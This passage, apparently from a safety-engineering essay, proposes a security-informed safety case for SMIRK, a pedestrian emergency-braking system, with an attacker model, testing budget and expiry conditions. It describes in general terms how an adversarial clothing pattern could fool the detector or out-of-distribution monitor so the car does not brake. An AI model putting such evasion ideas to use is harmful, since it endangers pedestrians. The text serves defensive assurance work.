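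The pattern on a jacket can't trigger the height rule unless it changes the size of YOLOv5's detection box. An attacker would have to fool the detector as well, which is harder than spoiling an autoencoder's reconstruction. If the height rule replaced the autoencoder as the veto, unusual clothing alone would no longer keep SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian.

The rule would be weaker in other ways. It would accept a cardboard figure or a post of the right height, and it might reject a small child if the camera's bounding box was a few pixels too short. It also relies on that box, so the two checks are only partly independent. A safety case could claim that a patterned surface alone can't cause a veto, but not that the system recognizes pedestrians reliably. Even the first claim would need testing, because nobody has built this version of SMIRK.

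### Describing the attacker

The remaining option is to specify an attacker and measure how often its attacks succeed. Unlike the proofs, the resulting claim can cover printed patterns, object detectors and the vehicle's response. Assessors can also dispute it on specific grounds, such as that the attacker has too little time or too few attempts.

Such a claim belongs in a security-informed safety case, in which engineers treat deliberate attack as another cause of the hazards already in the argument. For each claim in the tree, they ask how someone could make it false. For SMIRK, the claim that the system responds acceptably to an anomaly raises the question of who could cause a false anomaly, and the answer becomes a new branch with its own evidence. Borg and colleagues cite Amorim and colleagues (2017) on combining safety and security engineering in cars.

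Combining the two also creates conflicts. A security team may want to retrain the network within days of a new attack, but the safety team then has to measure the ordinary miss rate and false-alarm rate again. Even for a single pedestrian on an empty road, SMIRK's safety case consists of 34 pieces of documentation, and many of them would need an update.

The main weakness of a tested claim is that it covers only the methods the testers tried. Field monitoring can reveal some failures, but a successful evasion triggers no alarm, so developers need to collect other signs. In a car with SMIRK's design, these could include a driver braking hard for an object that the monitor has just rejected, or pressing the accelerator while the car is braking automatically. Repeated alarms at the same place might point to a pattern that somebody has left by the road.

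An expiry date deals with attacks that nobody has used yet. It requires the developer to repeat the tests with current methods even if the field data look normal. The date is a judgement, since nobody can calculate when someone will invent a better attack. Borg and colleagues suggest SMIRK as a platform for studying "dynamic safety cases", which engineers update as the system changes. Engineers could also update them as attackers' methods change.

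### Rewriting SMIRK's requirement

SMIRK is required to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data", with no limit on what the input may be or who made it. For the system tests of this requirement, the team selected 13 scenarios with basic shapes from 324 possible combinations, and ran each again with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape in these 26 runs. Even if the runs were independent and representative, that result would be compatible with a true rate of false braking of up to about 11%.

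The existing evidence supports a narrower claim that states the assumption: *in the simulator, inside the ODD and with no attacker, the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector mistook for a pedestrian, and it raised the share of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%.* The claim includes the increase in missed pedestrians because an assessor should see the downside of the rejections.

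A claim that includes an attacker could look like this. The figures are proposals, and no one has run the tests:

| Part | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Inside the ODD, the attacker makes SMIRK brake for a harmless object in fewer than 1% of approaches, and prevents it from braking for a pedestrian in fewer than 1%. Both limits hold with 95% confidence for the attacks tested. |
| Attacker | Someone who has SMIRK's public code, networks and images and can rehearse in the simulator, but cannot touch the car, its sensors or its files. |
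| Budget | Any pattern on one garment, or on one object up to 2 metres tall. No screens, projectors or lamps, and no changes to the road. |
| Evidence | An independent team spends three months designing patterns against the detector and the autoencoder together. It picks the best pattern for each aim and runs 300 new approaches with each, using the complete system and its normal threshold of 0.004. No attack succeeds. |
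| Conditions that void the claim | A change to either network, the threshold, the camera or the ODD; a published attack within the budget that defeats a similar monitor; a field incident that fits the attack; or 12 months since the tests. |

The claim covers both directions because SMIRK's monitor can cause harm in both. A team that tested only the original requirement would try to disguise harmless objects as pedestrians but would not test the jacket.

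The team should also run the 300 approaches under conditions that suit the attacker. At 78 metres, where SMIRK first checks a stationary pedestrian at top speed, the person is about 20 pixels tall and a jacket about 8. A pattern has little chance of working at that size, so including many fast approaches would lower the attack's average success rate. That average would understate the risk from an attacker who could choose a slow stretch of road, where the first check happens much closer.

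SMIRK would probably fail this test even without an adversarial pattern. In the verification images, the monitor rejected 3.8% of the correct detections of the construction worker. If it rejected him that often on the first image of an approach, SMIRK would never brake in about 11 of 300 approaches. The developers would have to change the design first, for example by training the autoencoder on more kinds of clothing, letting later images overturn a rejection, or removing the autoencoder's ability to block braking. Each change would need new tests for ghost braking.
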